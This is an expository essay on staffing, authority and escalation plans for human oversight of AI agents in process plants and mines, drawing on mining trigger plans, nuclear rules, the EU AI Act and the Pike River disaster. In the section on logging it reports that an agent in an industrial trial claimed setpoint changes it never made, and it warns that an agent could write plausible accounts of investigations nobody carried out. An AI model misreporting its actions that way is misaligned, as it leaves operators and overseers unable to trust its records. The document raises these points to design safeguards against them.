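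An operator with 20 years on the separator can fail for the opposite reason. He sees a steady level on the gauge, reads a message from the agent that the level is steady, and treats the two as independent sources. But the agent got its figure from the same gauge, which has frozen. Knowledge of how the agent works also goes out of date. Safe Work Australia's *Example opportunities and risks of AI and digital technologies* (2026), a fact sheet from the national workplace-safety body, warns that system updates may inadvertently disable sensors or alarms and leave workers unsure how to use the new version.

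A supervisor may have full formal authority but be reluctant to use it because of how the company measures her performance. In the earlier example, throttling the wells cost $5,000 and was worthwhile once the chance of a real fault passed 5 per cent. A supervisor who throttles at that threshold 20 times will cost the plant $100,000 in production and prevent, on average, one upset. Her monthly figures will include the lost production but not the savings from the upset she prevented. If her bonus depends on those figures, she will probably learn to wait until she is nearly certain there is a fault.

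Availability is the easiest condition to overlook, because the expert's name is on the list. The best compressor engineer in the company may be on call at home, with a phone that sometimes has no signal. If she fails to answer in time on one call in five, the safeguard fails just as often, however good her advice is. Making everyone reachable at all hours is a poor remedy, because tired people make worse decisions. Safe Work Australia lists the expectation that remote workers respond immediately, whatever else they are doing, as a cause of fatigue and excessive demands.

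### Statutory positions in Western Australia's mines

Mining regulators have long tried to define such roles in advance. Schedule 26 of the WA Government Gazette's *Work Health and Safety (Mines) Regulations 2022* (2022) lists positions that a mine must fill, with the functions and entry requirements for each. An underground ventilation officer needs a diploma or degree with a strong focus on mine ventilation, or an approved alternative. The officer must also complete a risk-management course, pass an exam on the law, and have worked two years at an underground mine, including six months with a ventilation officer. The driver of a winding engine, which lowers people down the shaft, must first spend 300 hours assisting under supervision.

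The regulations also require a mine operator, the company in charge of the mine, to appoint enough people that somebody is "capable of, and available to" carry out the functions of each position when required. Appointees accept in writing, and anyone who can't carry out the functions must tell the company or its senior executive at the site, and explain why. If a key position, such as underground manager, stays vacant for seven days, mining must stop until the company fills it.

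These are strong rules about staffing, but they don't set response times. "When required" could mean that a ventilation officer must answer an agent's message within two minutes or within two hours, so the site has to decide that itself.

The authority to stop work varies by position. An electrical supervisor's functions include stopping the use of any electrical plant considered dangerous. A ventilation officer plans and implements the ventilation system, monitors the air, and advises senior managers of deficiencies and precautions, but the listed functions do not include stopping work. If an agent slows a fan to save power and the officer believes methane is collecting, the officer may still have to persuade the underground manager to withdraw the miners, even if the officer is on shift and understands both the hazard and the agent. A mine that sends such escalations to its ventilation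 officer should therefore give the officer written power to stop work, or send the escalations to the underground manager at the same time.

The rules for statutory positions don't require anyone to understand automation. WorkSafe WA's *What are statutory positions and who is eligible for appointment?* summarises the entry requirements for every position: qualifications, exams, courses, experience and, for some certificates, age and character. The regulator's *Statutory Supervisors in WA Mining* (2025), which covers the front-line supervisors of places such as processing plants and workshops, says they should keep up to date through regular training but have no fixed recertification period. A supervisor who qualified before the mine bought an agent therefore stays qualified afterwards.

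High entry requirements also make qualified people scarce. Western Australia postponed its deadline for meeting the new criteria from March 2025 to March 2026. The original date could have left mines without the key staff they need to operate, according to *Worksafe WA heads off potential disaster* (Australia's Mining Monthly).

### Reactor operators and tailings engineers

US nuclear law is stricter about who may operate the equipment. At existing reactors, an operator is "any individual licensed under this part to manipulate a control", according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Candidates take a written exam and an operating test, and keep requalifying for as long as they hold the licence. A plant with a single running reactor needs at least two senior operators and two operators on site for every shift. Under plant procedures, operators may shut the reactor down if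 they think its safety is in jeopardy.

A tailings dam holds back the wet waste from processing ore. It may fail years after a bad design decision, so the engineer responsible for it needs continuity more than speed. An outside firm had declared the dam at Brumadinho in Brazil stable only months before it collapsed in January 2019, killing 270 people. Under the Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management, a voluntary code launched in 2020, the owner should appoint an engineer of record, normally a senior engineer from an outside firm. The owner must verify that this person has the necessary experience, skills and time, and set out the engineer's authority in a written agreement.

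The tailings standard also addresses the bonus problem. Under it, companies should base incentive payments or performance reviews for people responsible for a dam at least partly on public safety and the dam's integrity. A processing plant could do the same for any supervisor who answers an agent's escalations.

The arrangement suits slow changes, such as a wall that moves a few millimetres a month. But the engineer of record may be in another city when an agent detects a sudden rise in water pressure inside the dam, so someone at the site needs the authority to evacuate people downstream without waiting for an expert opinion.

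### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act covers understanding of the AI, the one condition that these older arrangements mostly leave out. Its oversight duties will apply to high-risk systems from December 2027 at the earliest. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the European Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as essential for all such systems.

Article 14 mainly covers how the provider designs the system. The people who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The provider must enable them to remain aware of automation bias. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

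Under Article 26, the deployer, here the company running the plant or mine, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, and inform workers before introducing the system at their workplace.

Neither article sets a response time or requires the overseer to be on shift. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough staff to answer, but a company might argue that an expert working office hours is sufficient. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak requirement, because training people about the bias has had little success in experiments. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual, but planted test cases would show whether the overseers catch errors.

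Stopping the agent doesn't stop the process, so a company should work out beforehand what takes over when someone presses the stop button.

| Regime | Competence in the hazard | Understanding of the agent | Authority | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australian mine positions | Exams, certificates, experience | No specific requirement | Varies by position | Enough holders, available when required |
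| US operators at existing reactors | Licence, tests, requalification | Only through general plant training | May shut the reactor down | Minimum number on each shift |
| Tailings standard | Experience with comparable dams | No specific requirement | Written agreement | Engineer must have the time |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "Necessary" competence and training | Required | Required | No explicit requirement |

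A site could take its entry requirements from mining, its minimum staffing per shift from nuclear power, its incentives from the tailings standard and its training on the agent from the AI Act.

### Whether an AI system can hold the duty

None of the four regimes lets an AI system hold one of these roles. The AI Act requires oversight by natural persons. The holder of a first-class manager's certificate for a Western Australian coal mine must be at least 25, of good character and trained in first aid.

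The closest example of people and automation sharing this work is a US rule for new reactors. Under load following, a reactor automatically adjusts its output in response to outside signals about demand. *Navigating Nuclear* (K&L Gates, 2026) explains that existing plants can't do this, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permits it under Part 53, a licensing route it adopted in March. At least one safeguard must be able to immediately reject any signal that could threaten safety. According to the text in eCFR, that safeguard can be an automatic protection system with conservative settings, an automated control system or a licensed operator.

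Software can therefore refuse on its own, a job that might fall to an operator in a chemical plant. But the rule leaves the legal duty with the licence holders. It also covers automated control in general, so reading it as approval for agents built on language models would be a stretch.

The NRC has so far mostly treated AI as something its existing rules can handle. In Nextgov/FCW's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a senior data scientist at the agency, described a review that found the regulations "fairly flexible enough". The agency's guidance may need more work. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a Southwest Research Institute analysis identified 71 regulatory guides with potential gaps, such as wording that implies a person will do a task by hand. A columnist at Fierce Network sees the agency's newer research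 on AI as a significant shift, though not a complete reversal.

### Guidance from workplace-safety regulators

Safe Work Australia's July fact sheet lists the risk that workers overseeing AI have limited authority to override a system's output, or are unclear about how to do so. It also warns that they may be "organisationally or even legally responsible" for AI decisions they can't control or explain. A company that appoints an overseer without real power may therefore create a workplace hazard.

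The fact sheet is part of wider guidance, which Thomsons' *AI at work* says was released on 23 July. Under this guidance, employers manage AI like any other workplace hazard, so they must eliminate the risk or, where that isn't reasonably practicable, reduce it as far as they reasonably can. OHS Reps' *New Safe Work Australia Guidance*, a union summary, lists human oversight and audits among the suggested controls. The fact sheet gives no measure of how much authority or time an overseer needs, and employers are likely to find that the hardest part.

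New South Wales has put the responsibility on management. Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW work health and safety laws* quotes a supporter of the state's bill, who told parliament that if a business delegates tasks to an algorithm that causes harm, "managers are responsible for the human impact". Many commentators think the general work health and safety duty already covered this.

Regulators of mines and process plants seem to have issued little guidance specific to overseeing AI agents. WorkSafe WA's December 2025 guidance on statutory supervisors does not mention AI. The most specific advice for plants still comes from the cyber security agencies, which advised against letting language models make safety decisions.

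### Responsibility and blame

The usual argument for requiring a human decision is that people are responsible for safety, while software can't lose a licence, pay compensation or go to prison. If a machine decided, nobody would be accountable for the result.

Accountability requires people to make the important choices at some stage, but it does not require them to approve every action as it happens. A separator's automatic trip closes the inlet without anyone's approval, and few people think this leaves nobody responsible. The engineers who chose the trip point, the company that maintains the sensor and the manager who accepted the design are all responsible. Whether someone should also approve each action depends on whether that person would improve the decision, and the evidence on missed errors gives reason to doubt that they would.

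Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher on technology and society, raised a more serious objection in 2019. She argued that the nearest human operator can be blamed for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She called this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

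One of Elish's cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only the command sent to the valve. The operators misunderstood the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Much of the early blame fell on them, although the panel had misled them.

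A later case resembles the oversight of an agent more closely. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone. They also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency and for removing the second person from its test cars, which made the driver's job harder. The driver was at fault, but Uber had also designed a job that people were likely to do badly.

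The same could easily happen in a control room. After an accident, the log might show that an operator approved the agent's proposal at 03:12, but not that it was the fortieth request of the night or that the screen left out a side effect. The operator would look responsible, even though the approval had not made the plant any safer.

The best reply to Elish is to keep holding operators responsible, but only for decisions they had the time to consider, the information to judge and the authority to refuse. If any of these was missing, whoever designed the job that way is responsible. This is fairer to operators and gives managers a reason to fix the job.

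The weakness of this reply is that companies write the job descriptions. A manager can record that an operator had two minutes, a full display and the right to refuse, even if refusals lead to awkward questions the next morning. Western Australia's mining regulations offer a partial remedy: position-holders who can't carry out their functions must report it, with reasons, or face a fine of up to A$7,000. If a site applied the same rule to overseeing agents, an operator with too many requests to review could say so in writing, and the company could not later claim it didn't know. Operators who report would need protection, since otherwise the rule might just add another failure to blame them for.

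### Fewer operators and more plant

Agents may let one operator cover several units, or let a newer operator do a veteran's job. Honeywell promotes both as benefits of the platform it developed from its trials with Borouge. The main risk of covering more units is that the operator will be busy when an escalation arrives. If each unit's agent sends 10 escalations at random times in a 12-hour shift, and each takes five minutes to handle, an operator covering one unit will already be busy with an earlier escalation when about 7 per cent of new ones arrive. With three units, the figure is 21 per cent. The response on the separator with a process safety time of 14 minutes had only two minutes to spare, so even a short wait could make it too late.

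Real upsets are worse than random ones because a single cause can disturb several units at once, as the storm did at Milford Haven. If one person is checking three agents built on the same model, all three might also misread the same kind of fault at the same time.

Inexperience affects the first two conditions. A new operator who learns to diagnose faults mainly from the agent's explanations is likely to make the same mistakes as the agent, so the human check is no longer independent. Experience requirements may not exclude such operators. A processing-plant supervisor in Western Australia needs two years of relevant work, but two years spent approving an agent's proposals would presumably count the same as two years spent running the plant.

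The case for smaller crews is still reasonable. Qualified people are scarce, as Western Australia's postponed deadline showed, and an overstretched expert may be better than a vacant post. An agent that handles routine adjustments can also give an operator more time to think, and a smaller crew on a hazardous site exposes fewer people to accidents.

The NRC's new Part 53 rules let applicants base staffing on analysis and create a lighter, general licence for operators at certain plants, particularly those with "no reliance on humans to implement core safety functions" (Orrick, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors*, 2026). Sensibly, the designer has to show that the plant can do without human intervention before the company gets the lighter requirements.

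NRC's *Proposed Part 57*, published in May for very small reactors, would go further by permitting remote or autonomous operation and reduced operator roles. Power Magazine reports that the proposal could allow one licensed operator to oversee a whole fleet. The draft still has separate licensing provisions for "operator-dependent facilities", according to the contents list in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors with Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026).

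Most refineries and chemical works are operator-dependent in this sense, because their safety calculations take credit for people's responses to alarms. A company that installs an agent should redo those calculations before it cuts the crew. It can remove the credit and add automatic safeguards, or run drills to show that the smaller crew responds in time when several units are upset together. Some of those drills should be run with the agent switched off. If the crew can't bring the plant to a safe state without the agent, the plant depends on it for safety, and the hazard analysis has to treat the agent's failure as a possible cause of an accident.

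## How escalation paths and response obligations are documented

Even a qualified operator at the console can lose minutes working out whom to call, which steps need approval, and whether a reading is bad enough to stop production. Sites therefore decide and document the answers in advance. Mining's trigger action response plans suit AI agents well because these tables also name the role responsible for each action.

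*Principal mining hazard management plan*, from the Western Australian regulator WorkSafe WA, gives an example table with four rows, one for each level of danger. Level 1 is normal. Level 2 is a minor deviation that requires more observation, level 3 is an elevated risk that requires restricted access or a change in operations, and level 4 requires everyone to leave. The plan must set out what workers, supervisors and managers each do at every level.

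Triggers should be measurable or observable, and should reflect changes from normal conditions as well as absolute values, according to the NSW Resources Regulator's *Withdrawal and emergency escape from underground coal mines* (2023). The August 1994 explosion at the Moura No. 2 coal mine in Queensland shows why changes matter. Cliff's *Trigger Action Response Plans (TARPs) in Underground Coal Mines* compares carbon monoxide readings from a newly sealed section of the mine with readings from earlier sealings. Just before the explosion, the concentration was no higher than in the earlier readings but was rising more than four times as fast, so a trigger based only on concentration could have missed the danger.

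### The slope plans at Bingham Canyon

Bingham Canyon is an open-pit mine in Utah, about 1,300 metres deep. Its owner cuts the walls steeply to recover more ore and accepts that some will move. *Trigger action response plan development and optimisation at the Bingham Canyon Mine*, by Bakken, Chapin and Abrahams, describes how the mine's engineers use 11 radar units to measure that movement and decide when people have to leave.

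| Level | Slope behaviour | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Little or no movement | Routine work |
| 2 | Steady movement | Pause mining, add radar; work may resume under controls such as daylight only |
| 3 | Accelerating movement | Remove people and equipment, close the area |
| 4 | Failure expected | Keep the area closed |
| 5 | Unexpected failure | Evacuate |

The lower levels depend on how far or how fast the slope has moved. Level 3 usually depends on the velocity ratio, which is the current speed divided by the speed some hours earlier, with a typical trigger of 1.3 to 1.5. For level 4 the engineers use inverse velocity, which is one divided by the speed. It falls towards zero as the slope accelerates, and they extend the trend to estimate when it will reach zero, which is the predicted time of failure. If a slope speeds up from 100 to 150 millimetres a day in 12 hours, the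 inverse falls from 0.0100 to 0.0067, and at that rate it reaches zero in another 24 hours.

The mine tested this method in October 2019 on a mass of loose rock called the Jordan Slide, above the road to the bottom of the pit. Closing the road early would have greatly reduced production, and crews could evacuate the area in under three hours. The engineers therefore kept the road open through level 3 and set level 4 to begin when failure was predicted within 24 hours. On 8 October, about 330,000 tonnes of rock came down in less than a minute. Everyone was already out, and an earth wall held all of the rock.

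Although the outcome was good, the engineers tightened the plan by changing the level 4 trigger from 24 hours to 36. The slope had failed sooner than every prediction they compared, and for the last two hours it had moved too fast for the radar to measure.

Two other slopes in the same pit needed different plans. The Lark Quartzite can go from first movement to failure in about 12 days and may skip a level, so the engineers compare speeds over 3 and 6 hours and clear the area at level 3. The O-Slide accelerates over days or weeks, so they compare speeds over 48 hours and pause mining at level 2, while there is still time to support the slope. Level 2 starts at 2.5 millimetres a day on the Lark Quartzite and at 18 on the Jordan Slide. Cliff reports that some mines have evacuated because they copied their triggers from other mines. An agent's triggers are likely to need similar local adjustment.

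Weather and mining equipment create noise in the radar data, which can cause a false escalation or, worse, a false return to a lower level. The mine guards against this with overlapping radars, and typically requires at least 24 hours of steady movement before it lowers the level. Bakken and colleagues do not report how many false escalations remained, so readers cannot tell how much production the mine lost because of its tight triggers.

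They also set the radar alarms tighter than the triggers in the plan, so the geotechnical team can check a movement before anyone has to stop work under the plan. A site could treat an agent's early warnings the same way, by sending them to a specialist as notifications and requiring a response only when a firmer trigger is met.

### Ontario's plans for seismic mines

In deep mines, stressed rock can burst from the walls with little warning. Such events caused five of Ontario's seven underground deaths from ground failure between 2000 and 2023, according to Workplace Safety North's *Reference Document for Developing Trigger Action Response Plan (TARP)* (2025). Since September 2023, provincial law has required underground mines to have a written seismic programme that sets out who responds to an event and how people re-enter afterwards.

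The document's sample plans have a normal level and three alert levels. Their best feature is the deadline next to most actions, such as "immediate", "same shift" or "before work resumes". A load of up to 15 tonnes is normal for the steel cables that hold up the roof. From 15 to 20 tonnes, someone inspects the area. Above 20 tonnes (80 per cent of the cable's capacity), work stops and the crew barricades the area.

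The sample also includes a plan for failures of the seismic monitoring system. If sensors fail on one level of the mine, an electrician goes to fix them during the same shift. If large parts of the system fail, the mine delays risky blasting in the affected area. If the whole system fails, work stops in high-risk areas and production blasting stops everywhere. If the outage continues and workers report large events that nobody can locate, everyone goes to the surface.

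Some of the other rows are weaker. The top level for a rockfall starts with a serious injury, trapped workers or major damage, so it is useful for organising the rescue but not for warning people beforehand. Some thresholds also contain errors. In the plan for laser scans, rock that has moved less than 5 centimetres between bolts is normal, level 1 starts above 7.5, and level 2 runs from 7 to 13. A reading of 6 therefore has no level and a reading of 8 has two, of which only level 2 bars entry until repairs are complete. Bingham Canyon's plan for the O-Slide has a similar gap between 0.5 and 1.3 millimetres a day.

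If a reading fits none of the levels in the table, an experienced engineer would probably respond sensibly, but software that applies the table literally might do nothing. Before approving a plan that an agent will use, the site should test it with the full range of readings to check that each falls into exactly one level.

### How many levels are useful

Bingham Canyon has five levels above zero, Western Australia's example has four, and Ontario's has three plus a normal level. Apart from the normal level and Bingham Canyon's level for a failure that has already happened, each has three. Cliff also arrives at three: an advisory level when conditions are abnormal, an alert level when the controls aren't working, and evacuation.

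An escalation level is useful only if it changes what someone does. Cliff jokes that in many coal mines the first two levels both mean telling the ventilation officer, and the third means evacuating. Bakken and colleagues warn that too many levels make it unclear which one applies. The speed of the hazard also limits how many human responses are possible. A slope that moves for months leaves time for three, but a separator that overfills in 14 minutes barely leaves time for one, with the automatic trip as backup.

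Level 1 means "normal" in Western Australia and "alert" in Ontario, so a contractor who has worked in both places, or a language model trained on documents from both, could confuse the two meanings. Names such as "advisory", "alert" and "withdraw" are safer than numbers.

Plans also need a way to deal with a problem that stays at a low level. Cliff has seen mines remain at the advisory level for many months, and suggests that the level should automatically rise to alert after a week. He adds that when a reading approaches the evacuation trigger, people commonly call a meeting to raise the trigger, and he recommends reviewing triggers while conditions are normal instead. The NSW Resources Regulator similarly says that a plan must end in a final response such as withdrawal, not in "more monitoring".

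A withdrawal plan also has to cover re-entry. The withdrawal conditions listed in WorkSafe WA's *Emergency plan for mining operations* include the trigger, the route, a check that everyone has left and a procedure for going back. The New South Wales regulator warns against re-entry after a brief dip below the trigger. Cliff advises mines to decide before an evacuation what information they'll need for re-entry, because they may be unable to install the instruments afterwards.

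### Alarm records, trouble-shooting guides and management of change

Process plants spread the same information over several documents. The alarm rationalisation record is the closest to a mining plan. A team reviews every alarm and writes down its likely cause, the consequence of ignoring it, the operator's action and the time available. If an alarm requires no operator action, the team removes it. For the separator's high-level alarm in the original example, the time available is the six minutes before the trip.

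Such a record is usually written on the assumption that the operator at the console will respond, so it lists no deputy and no default action if nobody does. This is reasonable for an ordinary alarm, which sounds in a room where somebody is on duty, but less so for an agent's message, which may go to an engineer's phone.

The second document is the trouble-shooting guide, which gives operators steps to recover from a deviation before it becomes an emergency. Bridges divides it into immediate actions, a check that the alarm is real, steps for finding and fixing the cause, and ways to fix or bypass the problem. Much of the text can come directly from the hazard analysis. For example, if the analysis lists an open bypass valve as a cause, the guide includes the step "Make sure the bypass is tightly closed".

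In an example from Bridges, a row of storage spheres feeds a plant. The team gave no credit to one low-level alarm, because the level reading was part of the cause. A second alarm, from the safety instrumented system, left operators more than 60 minutes to switch tanks. The team was prepared to credit this alarm provided that the response appeared in a trouble-shooting guide and each operator practised it yearly.

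Many companies have put these guides on the control-room screens, where one click opens them. An agent could usefully add the current readings to each step, but it shouldn't rewrite the steps, because the operators have practised the approved version and may not have time to notice a difference.

The third document is the management-of-change form. Under US process-safety rules, a company that wants to change equipment or procedures must first consider the technical basis, the effects on safety, the changes to operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. Affected workers must be trained before the change takes effect. The rules exempt a "replacement in kind", such as a new pump that meets the same specification as the old one.

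A new language model may escalate in different cases from the old one, so it isn't a replacement in kind. A vendor may still present it as one because it has the same name and connects to the same systems.

### What an agent adds to the document

An ordinary alarm has a setpoint that anyone can look up, but an agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions and tools, the documents it can search and the data it received. The document should record the exact version of each and list the actions the agent may take alone, those it may only propose, and those it has no access to.

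The agent also needs its own identity in the logs. If it works through the operator's account, an investigator who finds a valve command can't tell whether a person or the agent sent it. The log should show which agent proposed the command, who approved it and which system carried it out. It should take the commands from the control system rather than from the agent's reports, since an agent in one industrial trial reported setpoint changes it had never made.

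The site should keep the agent's message and the timestamped readings the agent used. Without the readings, nobody can later tell whether a wrong conclusion came from the agent's reasoning or from a faulty sensor. Data historians sometimes store only compressed data, which may leave out the brief flat line or spike that misled the agent.

The document needs to name a deputy and state what happens if nobody responds. The mining plans are a good model for both. The document also needs a fallback for when the agent fails or the site withdraws it, and Ontario's plan for losing seismic monitoring is a good basis for one.

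| Level | What has failed | Response on the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Agent late or missing on one vessel | Operator resumes the hourly flow comparison; technician investigates the same shift |
| Advisory | Agent missing on several vessels | Supervisor postpones start-ups and bypasses there |
| Alert | Agent missing everywhere | Extra operator comes in; jobs that relied on the agent's monitoring stop |
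| Safe state | Agent missing and an upset that the crew can't diagnose | Operator shuts the unit down |

The fallback should be stricter when little else can detect the danger. Bingham Canyon goes straight to level 4 if it loses real-time radar, because people can't see a slope move a few millimetres. The separator still has its alarm and its trip, so its operators can carry on for a while without the agent. If the company has cut the crew because of the agent, the remaining operators may not be able to carry on, and the company may not have the extra operator listed in the table.

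### Which changes should reopen the document

A site should reopen the document after any change that could alter what the agent escalates, proposes or does:

- a new model version, including one the vendor installs without notice;
- any edit to the agent's standing instructions, even a change of wording;
- new tools, permissions or reference documents;
- a new, moved or recalibrated sensor that the agent uses;
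- a change in the process, such as a new well or a higher setpoint;
- a change in who answers, or in how many units that person covers.

Wording belongs on the list because nobody can reliably predict its effect by reading it. Adding "be concise" to the agent's instructions, for example, might lead it to leave the raised gas reading out of a summary.

A site can limit the paperwork for new model versions by saving past events and replaying them through each version. An engineer can quickly approve a version that escalates everything the old one did, and a full review is needed only if it misses something. The number of saved events matters because a version that catches all of 20 hazardous cases could still miss up to 14 per cent of similar ones, at 95 per cent confidence. With 200 cases, that limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. The vendor also has to agree not to change the model until the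 site has run the test.

Bakken and colleagues require that everyone accountable for a response review and sign any new or revised plan. This is a good rule for AI agents too, because the IT department that installs a new model can't promise that a shift supervisor will answer within two minutes.

### A complete entry for the separator

The entry below is for the slower version of the separator example, in which the trip acts at about 24 minutes and a human response has to finish within 15 minutes. All times are counted from when the drain valve sticks.

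| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Separator overfills and liquid reaches the compressor |
| Trigger | Flow in exceeds flow out by 0.2 cubic metres a minute for 2 minutes, or by 1 cubic metre in an hour; fixed software makes the comparison |
| First person | Control-room operator on duty: acknowledge by minute 4, find the cause by minute 9, act by minute 13 |
| Deputy | Shift supervisor: receives the message at minute 4 if the operator hasn't acknowledged it; acknowledge by minute 6, act by minute 15 |
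| Evidence shown | Both flows, both level sensors, the valve's commanded and measured positions, minutes left before the trip, and whether the trip is in service; the agent's diagnosis follows separately |
| Permitted decisions | Throttle the wells; open the bypass once someone has read the gauge at the vessel; shut the unit down; reject the message with a reason |
| Agent's limits | May diagnose the fault and prepare a command; can't send the command, silence an alarm or close the entry |
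| Default on silence | Control system halves the flow from the wells at minute 6 if nobody has acknowledged, or at minute 15 if nobody has acted |
| Final response | Automatic trip; if the trip is out of service, the default is to shut the wells completely |
| Closure | Maintenance has repaired and tested the valve, and the flows have matched for 30 minutes; the shift supervisor signs |
| Record | Readings, messages, names, times, commands, reasons, agent version, and the cause that maintenance found |

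The times allow only one deputy. If the supervisor acknowledges at minute 6, needs 5 minutes for the diagnosis and 4 to act, the response ends at exactly minute 15. A third person would finish at minute 17. The default action therefore has to start at minute 6, and halving the flow at that point delays the trip from minute 24 to about minute 41. The hazard analysis team first has to confirm that a sudden drop in flow won't endanger the equipment downstream.

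The second default, at minute 15, covers cases where an operator acknowledges the message and then gets called away. Without it, the acknowledgement would stop the message from reaching the supervisor even though nobody was working on the problem.

On a night when the plan works, the message arrives at minute 2 and the operator acknowledges it at minute 3. At minute 8 a technician reports that the gauge is high and the valve is shut. The operator opens the bypass at minute 10. The level falls, but the entry stays open and appears in the handover note, which draws on the register of open entries rather than the agent's summary. The next afternoon a fitter frees the valve and tests it, and the supervisor closes the entry.

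If the operator had rejected the message because the flow meter was faulty, the entry would also have stayed open until someone repaired the meter. Unless a rejection leads to a repair or a change in the trigger, the same false message will come back.

### How to audit the entries

Cliff wants every action in a plan to have a due time and an audit that confirms someone did it. With an agent, the logs already contain most of the data for this.

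| Measure | What to examine | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to acknowledge | The slowest 5 per cent | A reply within a second may be a reflex |
| Share unanswered | How often the deputy or the default had to step in | 20 answers in a row are consistent with a 14 per cent failure rate |
| Overrides | The reason given, and who was right | A low rate can mean a good agent or an inattentive operator |
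| Later outcomes | Whether the hazard was real | Hazards that nobody escalated leave no entry |
| Time open | Entries more than a week old | People may close entries early to improve the figure |

Records of overrides are of little use unless they also show what happened later. Two sites might each receive 400 escalations a year and reject 60, giving both an override rate of 15 per cent. If 2 of the rejected escalations turn out to be real faults at the first site and 20 at the second, the second site has a serious problem with its operators, its agent or the evidence on its screens.

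To find hazards that nobody escalated, an auditor has to start with trips, emergency repairs and incident reports, then check whether the agent had data that should have triggered an escalation. This is slow, and it's the part of the audit a busy site is most likely to skip.

### Pike River

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine in New Zealand and 29 men died. The mine had many records. In the 48 days before the explosion, workers and their supervisors had reported explosive levels of methane 21 times and lower but potentially dangerous levels 27 times, according to the *Commission's Report* of the Royal Commission on the Pike River Coal Mine Tragedy. The last reports were made on the morning of the explosion.

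The mine also had a trigger action response plan for gas alarms, which the mine manager had signed in December 2008. But according to the Commission's chapter *Gas monitoring*, the plan was not in use and key people didn't know it existed. One part of the plan had three trigger levels, but the methane section had four. The top trigger required gas to persist for a "prolonged period", which the plan didn't define. The control-room staff had asked for training in gas monitoring shortly before the explosion but had not yet received it.

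Gas monitoring was also poor. A methane sensor at the bottom of the ventilation shaft failed on 4 September, and for 11 weeks the control-room screen displayed a note that it was faulty and "waiting for spare". The mine manager told the Commission he didn't know about the fault. The sensor at the top of the shaft couldn't show more than 2.96 per cent methane, and nobody had connected it to the software that made controllers acknowledge alarms. Some miners covered the sensors on their machines so that gas wouldn't cut the power. At least 14 written reports described such bypasses, and many of those reports had no sign-off from management.

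On 30 October, a roof fall at Pike River blew over a ventilation barrier and left explosive gas in a tunnel. This closely resembled one likely cause of the later disaster. According to the Commission's *What happened at Pike River*, the production manager marked the incident form "closed" on 19 November, the day of the explosion. The form mentioned an "extensive investigation", but the Commission found no evidence of one. The box for a possible systematic failure was ticked "no".

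The Royal Commission found that managers had also written off a backlog of incident investigations in October. Four days before the explosion, the mine manager told the board that gas was "more a nuisance" than a significant problem. Yet the company made a concerted effort to measure methane for New Zealand's emissions trading scheme, where errors had commercial consequences.

An AI agent might have combined the methane reports and sent a clear warning. But the people who would have received it already had the reports, and they were under heavy pressure to produce coal. Better detection would have helped only if the warning had gone to someone willing to stop the mine or had triggered an automatic response that was hard to bypass.

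### Whether detailed plans breed box-ticking

Critics argue that detailed plans teach people to complete forms instead of controlling hazards, and the record of the Pike River mine supports this criticism. *Lessons from Pike River* (2013) counts more than 1,000 reported incidents at the mine and only five completed investigation reports. An agent could make this worse because it can complete a form in seconds, including a plausible account of an investigation that nobody carried out. Closing an incident should therefore require evidence from outside the form, such as a test of the repaired valve.

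Drills and reviews are the usual safeguards against a faulty plan. New South Wales advises coal mines to simulate an emergency at least once a year, and Western Australia requires mines to test their emergency plans at least that often. At Pike River, a drill that began with a high methane reading in the control room would probably have shown within minutes that staff did not know the plan and that the controllers had not been trained. At Bingham Canyon, engineers reviewed a plan that had just worked and found a weakness in it.

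If a site with four crews drills only one of them each year, however, an operator may wait four years for a turn. Short exercises on single entries, such as the separator's, would reach everyone sooner. They would also show which entries nobody can follow, and the site could shorten or remove those.

Drills do less to counter production pressure, because stopping work in a drill loses almost no output. The law required miners at Pike River to withdraw at 2 per cent methane, yet one told investigators that his crew had stayed for at least 10 minutes in more than 5 per cent after their supervisor told them to finish the job quickly. More practice would not have changed that order, but a list of overdue and rejected escalations might, if it went every week to someone who could stop the work and whose pay didn't depend on output.
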